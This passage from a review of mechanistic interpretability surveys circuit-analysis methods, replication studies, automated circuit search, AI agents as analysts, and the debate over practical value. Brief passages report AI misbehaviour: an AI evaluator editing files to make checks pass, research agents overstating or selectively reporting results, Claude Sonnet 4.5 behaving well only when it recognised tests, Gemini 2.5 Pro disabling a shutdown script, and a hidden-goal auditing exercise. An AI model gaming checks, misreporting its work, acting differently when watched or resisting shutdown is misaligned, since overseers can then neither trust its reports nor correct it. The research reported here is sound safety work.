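Another weakness of causal abstraction comes from the map between the network and the algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task can match any network that performs it. The proof relies on several assumptions, including that every layer preserves all the information in the input.

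They demonstrated the problem on the name task, using an algorithm that first records whether the names come in the order ABBA or ABAB and then picks the answer. With a flexible map, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained Pythia models, which had random weights and could not do the task. An untrained model's activations still contain the names and their order, so a sufficiently powerful map can do the calculation that researchers attribute to the model.

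A linear map is much less able to do this. Its score rose with the model's accuracy during training and came close to 100 per cent only at the end. But the score sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task.

Some evidence supports using only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known example of a pretrained language model that represents such a variable non-linearly, although some features need several dimensions. But small recurrent networks do use non-linear representations, so restricting the maps to linear ones is an assumption about the model, and a high score can't confirm it.

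Testing on new inputs is a useful check. Sutter and colleagues' flexible map scored perfectly on names from its training data but low on names outside it, so the match did not generalise.

### Statistical tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, put six circuits through three demanding tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each outscore the other on about half of the prompts. The researchers allowed anything from 40 to 60 per cent.
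- Independence: once the circuit has been removed, the scores of what is left should be unrelated to the full model's scores.
- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one that the researchers added at random.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits compiled from programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction in a small transformer | fail | pass | pass |
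| Completing Python documentation in a small transformer | fail | fail | pass |
| Choosing a name in GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |
| Choosing a later year in GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |

The equivalence test is so strict that failing it is only weak evidence against a circuit. The test measures how often the circuit scores lower than the model, but not by how much. A circuit that always scored slightly lower would fail, even if it recovered 99 per cent of the model's performance.

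The other failures are more informative because they suggest that the rest of GPT-2 small also carries information about these tasks and that the published circuits contain unnecessary connections. Removing about half of the connections in the year circuit, or a fifth of those in the name circuit, hardly changed faithfulness.

Even so, both GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's connections. Shi and colleagues caution that the results depend on the experimental setup and that they did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference.

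### Shrinking a circuit by retraining the model

The GPT-2 name circuit had too many subsets to test them all, whereas a circuit with 13 connections has only 8,192. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, therefore retrains the model so that a smaller circuit is enough for the behaviour. Each round has three steps:

1. Estimate how important each connection is and cut the weakest, starting with 30 per cent.
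2. Train a small set of added weights so that the model reproduces its original output through the remaining connections.
3. Keep the cut if accuracy on the task and general text prediction stay within set limits. Otherwise, undo it and try a smaller one.

Senthil Kumar tested this on 32 combinations of four behaviours and eight models. In 30 of them, the circuit was smaller than the one that a leading search method found in the unmodified model. On average it was about eight times smaller. The same search without retraining gave larger circuits in 29 combinations, so most of the reduction came from changing the model. Nineteen circuits were small enough to test exhaustively, and 11 of them contained no unnecessary connections.

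This is a stronger result than most minimality tests give, but it applies to the retrained model. Some evidence suggests that the circuit is also informative about the original model. The two models gave the same answer on a median of 96.5 per cent of test prompts, and the connections that survived had mostly ranked highly before retraining. In 10 of the 11 cases where a comparison was possible, the condensed circuit also predicted the original model's errors better than a circuit of the same size from the unmodified model.

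The name task shows that condensing a circuit can leave out relevant heads. The condensed circuit in GPT-2 small had 24 heads, including 17 of the 26 that Wang and colleagues had described. The method kept all three name movers but dropped three of the eight backup name movers, probably because it cuts the connections that matter least in the intact model.

Senthil Kumar also ran a causal abstraction test by swapping the information that the S-inhibition heads carry. The answer changed as predicted in 93.0 per cent of cases with the retrained, condensed circuit, but in only 64.5 per cent with the unmodified model. The condensed circuit therefore fits the published explanation better than the original model does, probably because the original has other connections that carry some of the same information. Condensation is a good way to find hypotheses about the original model, but researchers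 still have to test them on that model.

### The seven cases compared

None of the seven cases meets all six standards. Modular addition comes closest, partly because the network is small and the task has a limited number of inputs. A dash in the table means the studies did not report that test.

| Case | Parts located | Circuit works alone | Roles tested | Predicts new cases | Built by hand | Accuracy proved |
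|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve detectors | yes | – | yes | yes, on drawings and rotated photographs | yes, tested on drawings | – |
| Modular addition | yes | yes | yes, though less exactly for 79 of 512 neurons | yes, on every pair of numbers | – | only for related networks: at least 95% in 45 of 100 |
| Induction heads | yes | partly | yes, in small models | yes for random tokens, less so for few-shot tasks | – | – |
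| Names in GPT-2 small | yes, for heads | 87%, but depends on the test | for the main heads, not the MLP layers | partly | – | – |
| Rhymes and line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku | partly | – | partly, by changing features and activations | partly, on a few poems and altered prompts | – | – |
| Comparing and adding numbers | yes | about 90% for years, 97% for addition in Llama3-8B | partly, and accounts of addition differ | partly | – | – |
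| Labels from examples | partly | 49–77% with 79 heads | partly | partly, but not attention in longer prompts | – | – |

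## Whether findings repeat across models and analysts

Most of the evidence in these case studies comes from one team that analysed one model on one set of prompts. Other researchers can test whether a finding repeats in four ways:

- rerun the analysis on the same model and data
- use a new sample of prompts for the same task
- try another model or another task
- have another analyst, human or AI, interpret the same components

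A finding can pass one of these tests and fail another, so the statement that a circuit "replicates" means little without knowing what changed.

### Same model, same data

The easiest test should be to rerun the published code. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, tried this on 30 interpretability projects using an AI agent, a language model that can run code, look at the results and decide what to do next. People wrote ten of the projects. Another AI agent produced the other twenty, of which ten were replications of published studies and ten were investigations of open questions.

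Over 90 per cent of the projects failed at least one check of reproducibility, and 80 per cent failed at least one check of coherence, such as whether the results support the conclusion. These figures probably make the field look worse than it is. An AI agent produced two thirds of the projects, and a project counted as failing a check if it failed in any of three runs. The checks also covered faults that don't affect the result, such as copying a block of code several times.

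Some of the faults were serious, though. One human-written project, on removing concepts from language models, reported experiments with probes and attacks, but its repository contained no code for either. In a replication of the GPT-2 name circuit, the research agent wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" its conclusion, but its circuit had kept −4.2 per cent of the model's performance, meaning that on average it scored the wrong name slightly higher than the right one. In a study of how a model completes acronyms, the research agent reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it had used only the first 20 examples. The evaluator got 0.72.

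Three of the researchers checked the same projects by hand, with one person per project. The evaluator found 67 of the 87 failures they identified, plus 51 they had missed. It agreed with them on more than 80 per cent of the checks. When it could read the files but not run anything, agreement fell to about 45 per cent, so reading a paper and its code seems to be a poor substitute for running the code.

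The circuit a search method finds can depend on the method's settings. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, kept the model and data fixed and varied the settings of a common family of search methods, which use gradients to estimate how much each connection matters. For the year task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one combination of settings gave a circuit with 28 connections and another gave a circuit with 10. The reported overlap implies that they shared only three connections. The two circuits were about equally good, since each gave a different answer from the full model on about a fifth of the prompts.

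### New samples of prompts

Méloux and colleagues argue that a circuit is an estimate from a sample, like an opinion poll, and that researchers should report how much it would change with another sample. To measure this, they ran the circuit search on 100 sets of prompts, each the same size as the original set and drawn from it at random with replacement. They also ran the search on new datasets of the same kind and on paraphrases of the prompts.

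They compared every pair of circuits with the Jaccard index:

overlap = connections in both circuits / connections in either circuit

For example, two circuits with 100 connections each that share 72 of them score 72/128, or 0.56. The results below are averages over GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, on up to three tasks: choosing a name, choosing a later year, and making a verb agree with its subject.

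| New sample | Average overlap | Prompts on which circuit and model differ |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled from the original prompts | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Surprisingly, resampling the old prompts changed the circuits more than using new ones did, perhaps partly because a resampled set contains fewer distinct prompts. The rows are also not fully comparable, because the researchers did not paraphrase the verb prompts.

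Part of the instability comes from the model itself. Ablating each connection directly in GPT-2 small showed that its effect varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of about half the average effect. The gradient method added more noise, and the standard deviation of its estimates was often larger than their average. A search then uses these scores to decide which connections to include in the circuit, so a small change in a score near the cut-off can add or remove a connection.

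Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamplings. The average in their own experiment is well below this. However, the index counts vital and marginal connections equally, so a circuit with a stable core could still get a low score. Some of the circuits were also poor. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, those for names and verbs differed from the full model on about 70 to 80 per cent of prompts. Disagreement between poor circuits is less worrying than it would be between good ones.

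*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) used narrower prompts and got steadier results. It looked for the circuit that lets a model predict whether a living or non-living thing comes next. The search was repeated on three random samples in each of four models, and the overlap was between 0.8 and 1.0. The prompts all followed one sentence template and included only cases where the model clearly succeeded, which probably made the results more consistent. The study also used only three samples per model, far fewer than 100.

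Samples can differ in a systematic way too. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divided addition problems into 64 groups by the number of digits in each number, from one to eight, and gave them to Gemma-2-2B. Sun did not choose a cut-off, but kept a score for each of the model's roughly 79,000 connections:

score of connection e = average of (performance without e − performance of the full model)

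Sun then calculated the rank correlation of the scores for each pair of groups. The correlation is 1 if the connections have the same order of importance in both groups, and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated.

When Sun linked groups with a correlation of at least 0.6, they formed about five families. One contained problems with numbers of equal length, and others contained problems where the first or the second number was longer. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 merged them all into one family, but a map of the scores that used no threshold showed the original families as separate clusters.

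Gemma-2-2B apparently uses different connections for 12345678 + 12 than for 12 + 12345678, although a model with one general method for addition should use the same ones for both. It was more accurate when the longer number came first, and for some lengths, swapping the numbers changed its accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Sun suggests that the unstable circuit may cause these errors, but the evidence is a correlation. The ranking of connections also includes thousands that probably hardly matter, and their order may be mostly noise. Still, if the circuit changes with the length of the numbers, two studies of addition in the same model could find different mechanisms just because they tested different ranges of numbers.

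### Other models and tasks

Two analyses can identify the same important heads, the same types of head, or the same steps leading to the answer. Analyses of different models can match only in the last two ways, because head 9.6 in one model has no special relation to head 9.6 in another.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found that the types of attention head in a circuit and the steps it carries out were consistent across models. They used Pythia, a family of open models with 154 saved copies of each from different points in training. They searched for circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and required each circuit to recover at least 80 per cent of the model's performance. The tasks were choosing a name, choosing a later year, matching a pronoun to a person's gender, and making a verb agree with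 its subject.

The same types of head appeared at about the same point in training, regardless of model size. Induction heads emerged in most models soon after 2 billion tokens, as Olsson and colleagues had found in other models. Name movers emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the models improved on the name task. Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn faster, and those with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters learned the name task more slowly than those with 410 million to 2.8 billion.

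As training continued, some heads performed their role more weakly or stopped, but other heads carried out the same steps and the models did not get worse at the tasks. A list of heads can therefore go out of date if a developer trains the model further, even though the description of the algorithm remains correct. Circuits also tended to be larger in larger models, and their size could change considerably during training.

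Copy-suppression heads work against the correct name in GPT-2 small but favour it in the Pythia models. In Pythia, earlier layers already predict both names strongly by the time these heads act, and the heads lower the logit of the name that occurs more often, which is the wrong answer. The heads follow the same rule in both cases, but an analyst who labelled them by their effect on the answer would have given them two different labels.

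Tigges and colleagues identified each type of head with a measure from earlier studies. This makes the models easy to compare, but it also makes a familiar algorithm easier to find than an unfamiliar one. The models all belong to one family, so the timing may differ in models with other training data. The study of made-up labels used three models from different developers, so it is stronger evidence in that respect, although one of its links did not repeat.

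Within a single model, two tasks can share heads. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compared the name task with questions about coloured objects. A prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and ask for the pencil's colour. The two circuits shared 25 of the 32 most important heads, or 78 per cent. Both tasks require the model to find a matching item earlier in the text and copy something. The overlap is evidence that some of the name circuit's heads do something more general than handle names. But a shared head could still do different things in the two tasks, and the result doesn't mean that one circuit could replace the other. Even variants of the name task often need different connections.

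Punzo and colleagues tested both kinds of generalisation in their study of living and non-living things. Their prompts came in pairs such as "The victim was examined by the" and "The victim was blinded by the". The first should be followed by a person, such as a doctor, and the second by a thing or event. They scored each prompt by the average logit of 400 to 450 nouns for people minus the average logit of a similar number of other nouns. The four models got both prompts right in 45 to 50 per cent of pairs, against 25 per cent for guessing, and the researchers looked for circuits only in those pairs.

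All four models reportedly share a similar layout. The first MLP layer processes information about the verb, later MLP layers turn it into a preference for one kind of noun, and attention heads mostly carry information between positions. Ablating the 20 most important connections destroyed almost all of the behaviour in every model.

Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because the vectors for the two kinds of verb were already separate before the first layer, where a vector is little more than the model's dictionary entry for the word. The circuits also differed greatly in size. Qwen 3 4B needed 1.74 per cent of its connections to reach 85 per cent faithfulness, while the other models needed 7 to 13 per cent.

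The researchers then tried each circuit on changed prompts. They used new sentences from a standard set of grammar tests, or they changed the possible endings from common nouns to names, or they did both. The table shows the circuit's accuracy, with the full model's in brackets:

| Model | New sentences | New endings | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 95% (85%) | 69% (100%) | 5% (86%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70% (92%) | 83% (100%) | 47% (84%) |
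| Llama 3.2 3B | 91% (89%) | 89% (100%) | 17% (94%) |
| Qwen 3 4B | 33% (84%) | 79% (100%) | 52% (94%) |

Most of the circuits still worked after one change, but none worked well after both, although the full models did. Qwen's weak result on new sentences may be related to its circuit's small size. When the researchers searched again using names as endings, the new circuits overlapped with the old ones by about 0.4 to 0.7. The four models therefore share a rough order of steps, but within each model, the circuit depends on how the researchers define the task.

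### Other analysts

All these comparisons rely on someone deciding what a component does. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave six published circuits to an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The circuits included those for names and years in GPT-2 small, the name circuit in Pythia-160M, and one that LLaMA-7B uses to track which object is in which box.

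The agent received 20 prompts and a list of the circuit's components, but not their roles. For each component, it proposed hypotheses, chose experiments such as activation patching, and revised its hypotheses, averaging 4.5 rounds. Claude then grouped components with similar roles, and GPT-5 judged whether the descriptions matched the published ones. The agent did fairly well but didn't consistently match the human analyses. A simpler system that received a fixed set of results and couldn't run its own experiments did about as well.

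Some disagreements raised doubts about the published labels. Tigges and colleagues had described head 2.6 in Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this pattern. Haklay and colleagues then checked the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases. That is still much more often than would be expected in a long text from a head with no preference, so the label has some basis, but it overstates how regularly the head attends to the previous token. Several heads in the box-tracking circuit also did not consistently match their published description.

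Agreement between the agent and the published studies is also hard to interpret because the agent, Claude, may have learned the published results in training. When the researchers asked it to describe the GPT-2 name circuit without running any experiments, it listed the heads and their roles. It got the name movers, S-inhibition heads and induction heads right, but made a few mistakes, such as adding two heads to the duplicate-token class. During the analysis, it had never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations did not use the published terms.

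To find out whether the agent was using its experiments at all, the researchers mixed shuffled data into the results it received:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Claude's accuracy hardly changed when the evidence was slightly noisy but dropped substantially once the noise level α exceeded 0.7. Noise would have made no difference if Claude had relied only on memory, so it did use the evidence. But it may also have used its memory when the evidence was only moderately noisy, so an AI agent that rediscovers a famous circuit is not an independent second analyst.

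Haklay and colleagues also tried a test that needs no human labels. If two heads do the same job, swapping their QK matrices or their OV matrices should hardly affect the model's output. They used the size of the effect as a distance between heads, then scored how well each grouping put similar heads together. On the five tasks they tested, the human groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21 and random groupings between −0.28 and −0.18, where higher is better. These scores support grouping the heads into the published classes, but they can't show that the description of each class is correct.

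Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, reduced the problem of memory by using 84 small transformers with known circuits. The circuits came from short programs for tasks such as counting and sorting, so the researchers knew what each of the 163 components was supposed to do. They tested agents running on four language models. The best agent put 79 per cent of components in the correct category out of five, and the agent that was best at describing the whole task got 83 per cent right.

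Stronger models usually formed hypotheses that fitted what they had observed, but were less reliable at testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but only 52 per cent of its attempts to run code worked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 93 per cent of its attempts but designed weaker tests. Better tools could fix many of the coding errors, which often involved array shapes or misuse of a software library.

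Agents sometimes explained a network correctly without running a causal test. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, without prescribing a procedure. It ran a causal test in only 15 cases, relied on observation in 12, and guessed the task from the examples without loading the network in the other four. It still identified the task as often as the agent that was required to test its hypotheses.

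The researchers also tried a circuit with ten components that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. They worked out reference roles from their own interventions, and human judges compared the agents' descriptions with these:

| Agent's model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini had been the best at describing the small circuits, but here it often assumed that a component caused the answer because the component's output was correlated with the answer. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but the results show how far analysts with the same circuit and tools can disagree. Most of that disagreement would disappear if analysts had to support each role they assigned with an intervention that worked.

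### A proposal for audits

Corrections to published circuits are scattered across later papers, blog comments and private messages. Lan and colleagues propose to collect them on a shared platform where researchers can post replications, failed experiments and partial results at any time. The community would turn recurring lessons into short guidelines, such as running a method on a random network to check that it finds nothing. Software would also record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. If one of these proved false, everyone following the claim would get a warning.

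Such a system could catch many of the faults that Bai and colleagues found, including missing code and conclusions that contradict the results. It would help less with deeper disagreements, such as the one over group multiplication. A checklist would not have produced the account that reconciled the two teams, though a public record of the conflict might have led someone to look for it sooner.

The main burden is reviewers' time. In the study by Bai and colleagues, people needed an average of 2.2 hours per project, and often more than 3.35 hours for human-written ones. Their AI evaluator took about an hour on the human-written projects. But until the researchers restricted its access, it sometimes edited the source files to make a check pass, despite instructions not to. A person would still have to review its work.

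Researchers also have little reason to volunteer to check a small part of someone else's paper, because it brings less prestige than publishing a new one. Lan and colleagues hope that public reviewing records, like programmers' profiles on code-sharing sites, would change this. Their proposal has no users yet, and they leave open who would govern the guidelines and how to enforce them without discouraging new methods. They also warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

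The computation needed to check whether findings repeat rises steeply with the size of the model. The stability test that Méloux and colleagues recommend repeats the search for a single circuit at least 100 times. They had enough computing power to measure the exact effect of every connection only in GPT-2 small. Lan and colleagues expect exhaustive tests to be infeasible for the largest models.

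## What the case studies have been used for

So far, the main users of circuit case studies have been other interpretability researchers. They have adopted the methods, tested new tools for finding circuits against the published ones, and learned how to analyse circuits by rerunning old experiments. They disagree about whether these uses justify the months of work that one circuit can take.

Path patching spread from the name-circuit study to other work, including Hanna and colleagues' study of the year task. The case studies also gave researchers a list of parts to look for, such as induction heads, name movers and copy-suppression heads. Many of these have a simple test, so an analyst can check for them within an hour of opening a new model.

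### Answer keys for automatic search

GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections between its heads and MLP layers, too many to test by hand. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. A researcher still chooses the behaviour, the prompts and the kind of component, and still has to explain the result. ACDC does the pruning:

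1. Start with the whole network, at the output.
2. Take one connection into the current component and replace what it carries with its value on an altered prompt.
3. Measure the KL divergence between the pruned network's predictions and the full model's. If it has grown by less than a chosen threshold, cut the connection permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Repeat for the component's other inputs, then move back towards the start of the network.

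Suppose the threshold is 0.01 and the divergence is 0.050. Cutting one connection raises the divergence to 0.054, an increase smaller than the threshold, so ACDC leaves that connection out. Cutting another raises it to 0.090, so ACDC restores that one. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. Each decision depends on the cuts before it, so the order can change the result, as it did in one experiment.

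Conmy and colleagues checked whether ACDC found the right connections by comparing its results with five known circuits. People had traced three of them in language models, and the other two came from tiny transformers compiled from programs. On the year task, ACDC kept 68 connections. All of them were in the published circuit, and they covered all five of its component types.

The search did worse on the name task, where it tended to miss the negative name movers. These heads lower the right answer's logit, so keeping them doesn't help preserve the logit difference. When the search was set to match the model's full predictions instead, it kept these heads only at very low thresholds.

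### When the answer key is wrong

Conmy and colleagues warned that the circuits identified by hand probably contained unnecessary connections and lacked some important ones. Tests by Shi and colleagues later supported the suspicion about unnecessary connections.

Using a published circuit as the answer key can penalise a good search method if the circuit contains errors. Suppose it lists 100 connections, 20 of which do nothing, and omits 10 that matter. A perfect search would return the 80 listed connections that matter and the 10 omitted ones. It would be marked as missing 20 and wrongly adding 10, while a method that repeated the analysts' mistakes would get full marks.

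The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) present in *MIB*, mostly avoids this problem by comparing circuits with the full model instead of with a published circuit. It covers the name task, arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions, in four models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Each method ranks a model's connections, and the benchmark tests circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the connections to all of them. Faithfulness is 0 for an empty circuit and 1 for the full model. Two scores summarise the results:

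CPR = average faithfulness over all circuit sizes

CMD = average distance between faithfulness and 1

If a method's circuits had a faithfulness of 0.8 at every size, its CPR would be 0.8 and its CMD 0.2. If the faithfulness were 1.2 at every size, the CPR would be 1.2 but the CMD would still be 0.2. CPR is therefore suited to finding the parts that help the model do the task, and CMD to explaining everything the model does, including the parts that work against the right answer. A method that estimates each connection's effect from gradients did best overall.

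Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to do the name task with a circuit they had specified, which gave them a more reliable standard for judging methods. They scored each method by how reliably it ranked the true connections above the others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best gradient method scored 0.81. Ablating every connection individually scored only 0.28, worse than a random ranking at 0.44, although the same approach had given the lowest CMD on the name task in GPT-2 small. The team ran this slow method on fewer prompts, which may explain its low score. It also measures connections one at a time, which can be a poor guide to what happens when many are missing. Even this test is not conclusive, because a circuit that researchers train into a network may differ from those that form on their own.

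Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe a public competition based on the benchmark, in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One team noticed that a connection's estimated effect could be positive in one sample of prompts and negative in another. After the team filtered out such connections and changed how it selected the rest, its circuits were about as close to the full model as the best existing ones on most tasks. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B they were much worse, with a CMD of 0.45 compared with 0.09 for the best existing circuits. Another team combined four methods and reached a CPR of 2.43 on the name task in GPT-2 small. The combined method is good at finding helpful parts, but on average its circuits show more than twice the effect of the full model.

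### An agent that learns to search

ACDC runs a new search for every behaviour. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) instead used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to train a single agent to find circuits in GPT-2 small. The twelve training behaviours were four versions each of just three: choosing a name, choosing a later year and completing Python documentation.

A gradient method first narrows the model's connections to 3,000 candidates. At each step, the agent cuts 1, 3, 10 or 30 connections, cuts everything leaving one component, or stops. Its reward for a cut is the change in

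w · (1 − k/3,000) − λ · max(0, target − f)

where k is the number of connections left and f is the circuit's faithfulness. The first term rewards small circuits. The second is a penalty that applies only when faithfulness falls below the target, and Khadka made λ large so that the agent would rarely accept it.

Khadka then froze the agent and tried it on seven new behaviours. Its circuit for choosing "he" or "she" contained all seven components that earlier researchers had named, and its circuit for verb agreement contained 11 of 12. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the pronoun circuit had 628 connections and GPT-2 small has only 156 heads and MLP layers, so a circuit of that size could include most of them. Random circuits of the same size did not reproduce the behaviour, which is better evidence.

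The table compares the agent with two existing methods on the practice behaviours, at a faithfulness of about 0.9 or higher. The number in brackets is how many times each method had to run the model.

| Behaviour | ACDC | Gradient ranking | MechRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 211 connections (11,918) | 1,000 | 1,123 (2,528) |
| Later year | 84 (4,383) | 100 | 464 (2,529) |
| Python documentation | 502 (19,940) | 2,000 | 725 (2,448) |

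ACDC found the smaller circuit for nine of ten behaviours. Training the agent took about 600,000 additional runs, and its best circuits for new behaviours needed about 40,000 more each, so counting only the agent's own runs understates the computation involved. Khadka claims only that a search procedure can carry over from one behaviour to another, not that it saves computation. The agent could not attempt induction, one of the best-studied behaviours, because a faithful circuit for it required about 16,000 candidate connections.

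### Training researchers

One of Khadka's answer keys, the pronoun circuit, came from a 2023 hackathon and is described as preliminary in the title of its report. Newcomers can attempt such a project because they can copy the procedure from earlier case studies and practise on the name circuit with TransformerLens' public notebook.

Some of this training has contributed to research. Conmy and colleagues credit Redwood Research's REMIX programme with supporting their work on ACDC, and one contributor built an early prototype there. This shows that people who practise on circuits can go on to make useful tools, but not that circuits provide better training than other interpretability projects.

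### The case against detailed studies

Critics object that researchers study models that few people use and pick the behaviours that are easiest to explain, which Wang and colleagues admitted was true of the name task. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had given up on completely reverse-engineering networks. The team considers GPT-2 small and toy models so artificial that researchers can easily describe quirks that do not generalise. The criticism is credible because Nanda, who leads the team, worked on several of the case studies.

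The team also doubts that the work can scale. The behaviours that now matter most involve large models, long chains of reasoning and tool use, and backup components make ablations hard to interpret even in small models. The team suspects that networks combine some clear structure with a long tail of messy rules, and that researchers have so far explained mainly the clear structure.

They recommend choosing a measurable task that stands in for a real safety problem, trying the simplest methods first, and judging interpretability by whether it helps. By that standard, the case studies have had little success. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists goals such as monitoring AI systems for dangerous reasoning, editing their behaviour and predicting what they will do in new situations, and concludes that the field has "considerable distance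 to cover" on most of them. It also argues that neurons and attention heads are too often polysemantic to be good units of analysis, an objection that applies to most published circuits.

### Audits and repairs

The clearest practical success that the DeepMind team describes did not involve a circuit. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour in its tests had dropped to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests, and behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic researchers used one pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted that direction, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. The direction might itself carry something that causes bad behaviour, though the DeepMind team doubts this. The researchers changed the result of the audit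 without needing to know which components detect a test or how they do it.

Other successes are similar. In one project that the team supervised, researchers removed unwanted concepts from a model's activations during further training, which could stop the model from learning to misbehave more widely. In an auditing exercise, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and colleagues who did not know the goal tried to discover it. Sparse autoencoders helped, but the auditors also had a dataset containing some of the suspicious training documents, so a good search of it could have contributed to their success.

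Some uses have failed. Google DeepMind's researchers expected detectors built on sparse autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Attempts to use these features to make models forget specific knowledge also went poorly. In another case, looking inside the model proved unnecessary. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script meant to shut it down, the team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. Once the prompt stated that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

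Circuit tracing has helped researchers discover how models work more than it has helped them fix models. The team considers the planning that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku to be progress, and it recommends attribution graphs as a standard tool wherever they are easy to make. Conmy and colleagues cite a 2023 language-model architecture as an application of mechanistic research. But none of these examples involved engineers tracing a faulty behaviour through its components and fixing the model by changing one of them.

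### The case for them

Detailed case studies can expose errors in methods that researchers apply more widely. Conmy and colleagues could tell that ACDC was missing the negative name movers only because Wang and colleagues had already found those heads by hand. Makelov and colleagues used the same task to show how patching a single direction can mislead. Knowing how these methods fail helps anyone who uses them to audit a large model, where there is no known circuit to check the results against. This is a good reason to keep a few very well understood circuits, but a weaker reason to add dozens more.

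Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, offer a broader defence. They regard interpretability as a natural science whose objects are unusual, because researchers know every weight and can repeat an experiment exactly. Researchers still don't know why a network handles new inputs as it does, so they have to observe, guess and test, as naturalists do. On this view, an explanation should match the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs, and only detailed work can establish that it does. They acknowledge that interpretability depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn. The disagreement over how models add numbers shows that this is still uncertain even for simple arithmetic.

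Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) replies to the DeepMind team that researchers are finding simpler and more rigorously faithful circuits, and that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is really going on. A reader objected that no one could hold every detail of a large model in mind.

Part of the dispute is about how soon research should produce results. The DeepMind team wants them within about ten years, and gives particular weight to the possibility that very powerful AI will arrive in two to five years. A commenter on the team's statement replied that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. The team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many are already doing so.

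Case studies are also becoming less laborious. AI agents can now explain many small circuits, though they still make mistakes that a person has to catch. If Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main function, labelling the parts will become easier. These changes would weaken the objection about labour, but researchers would still have to choose behaviours that matter outside the field.
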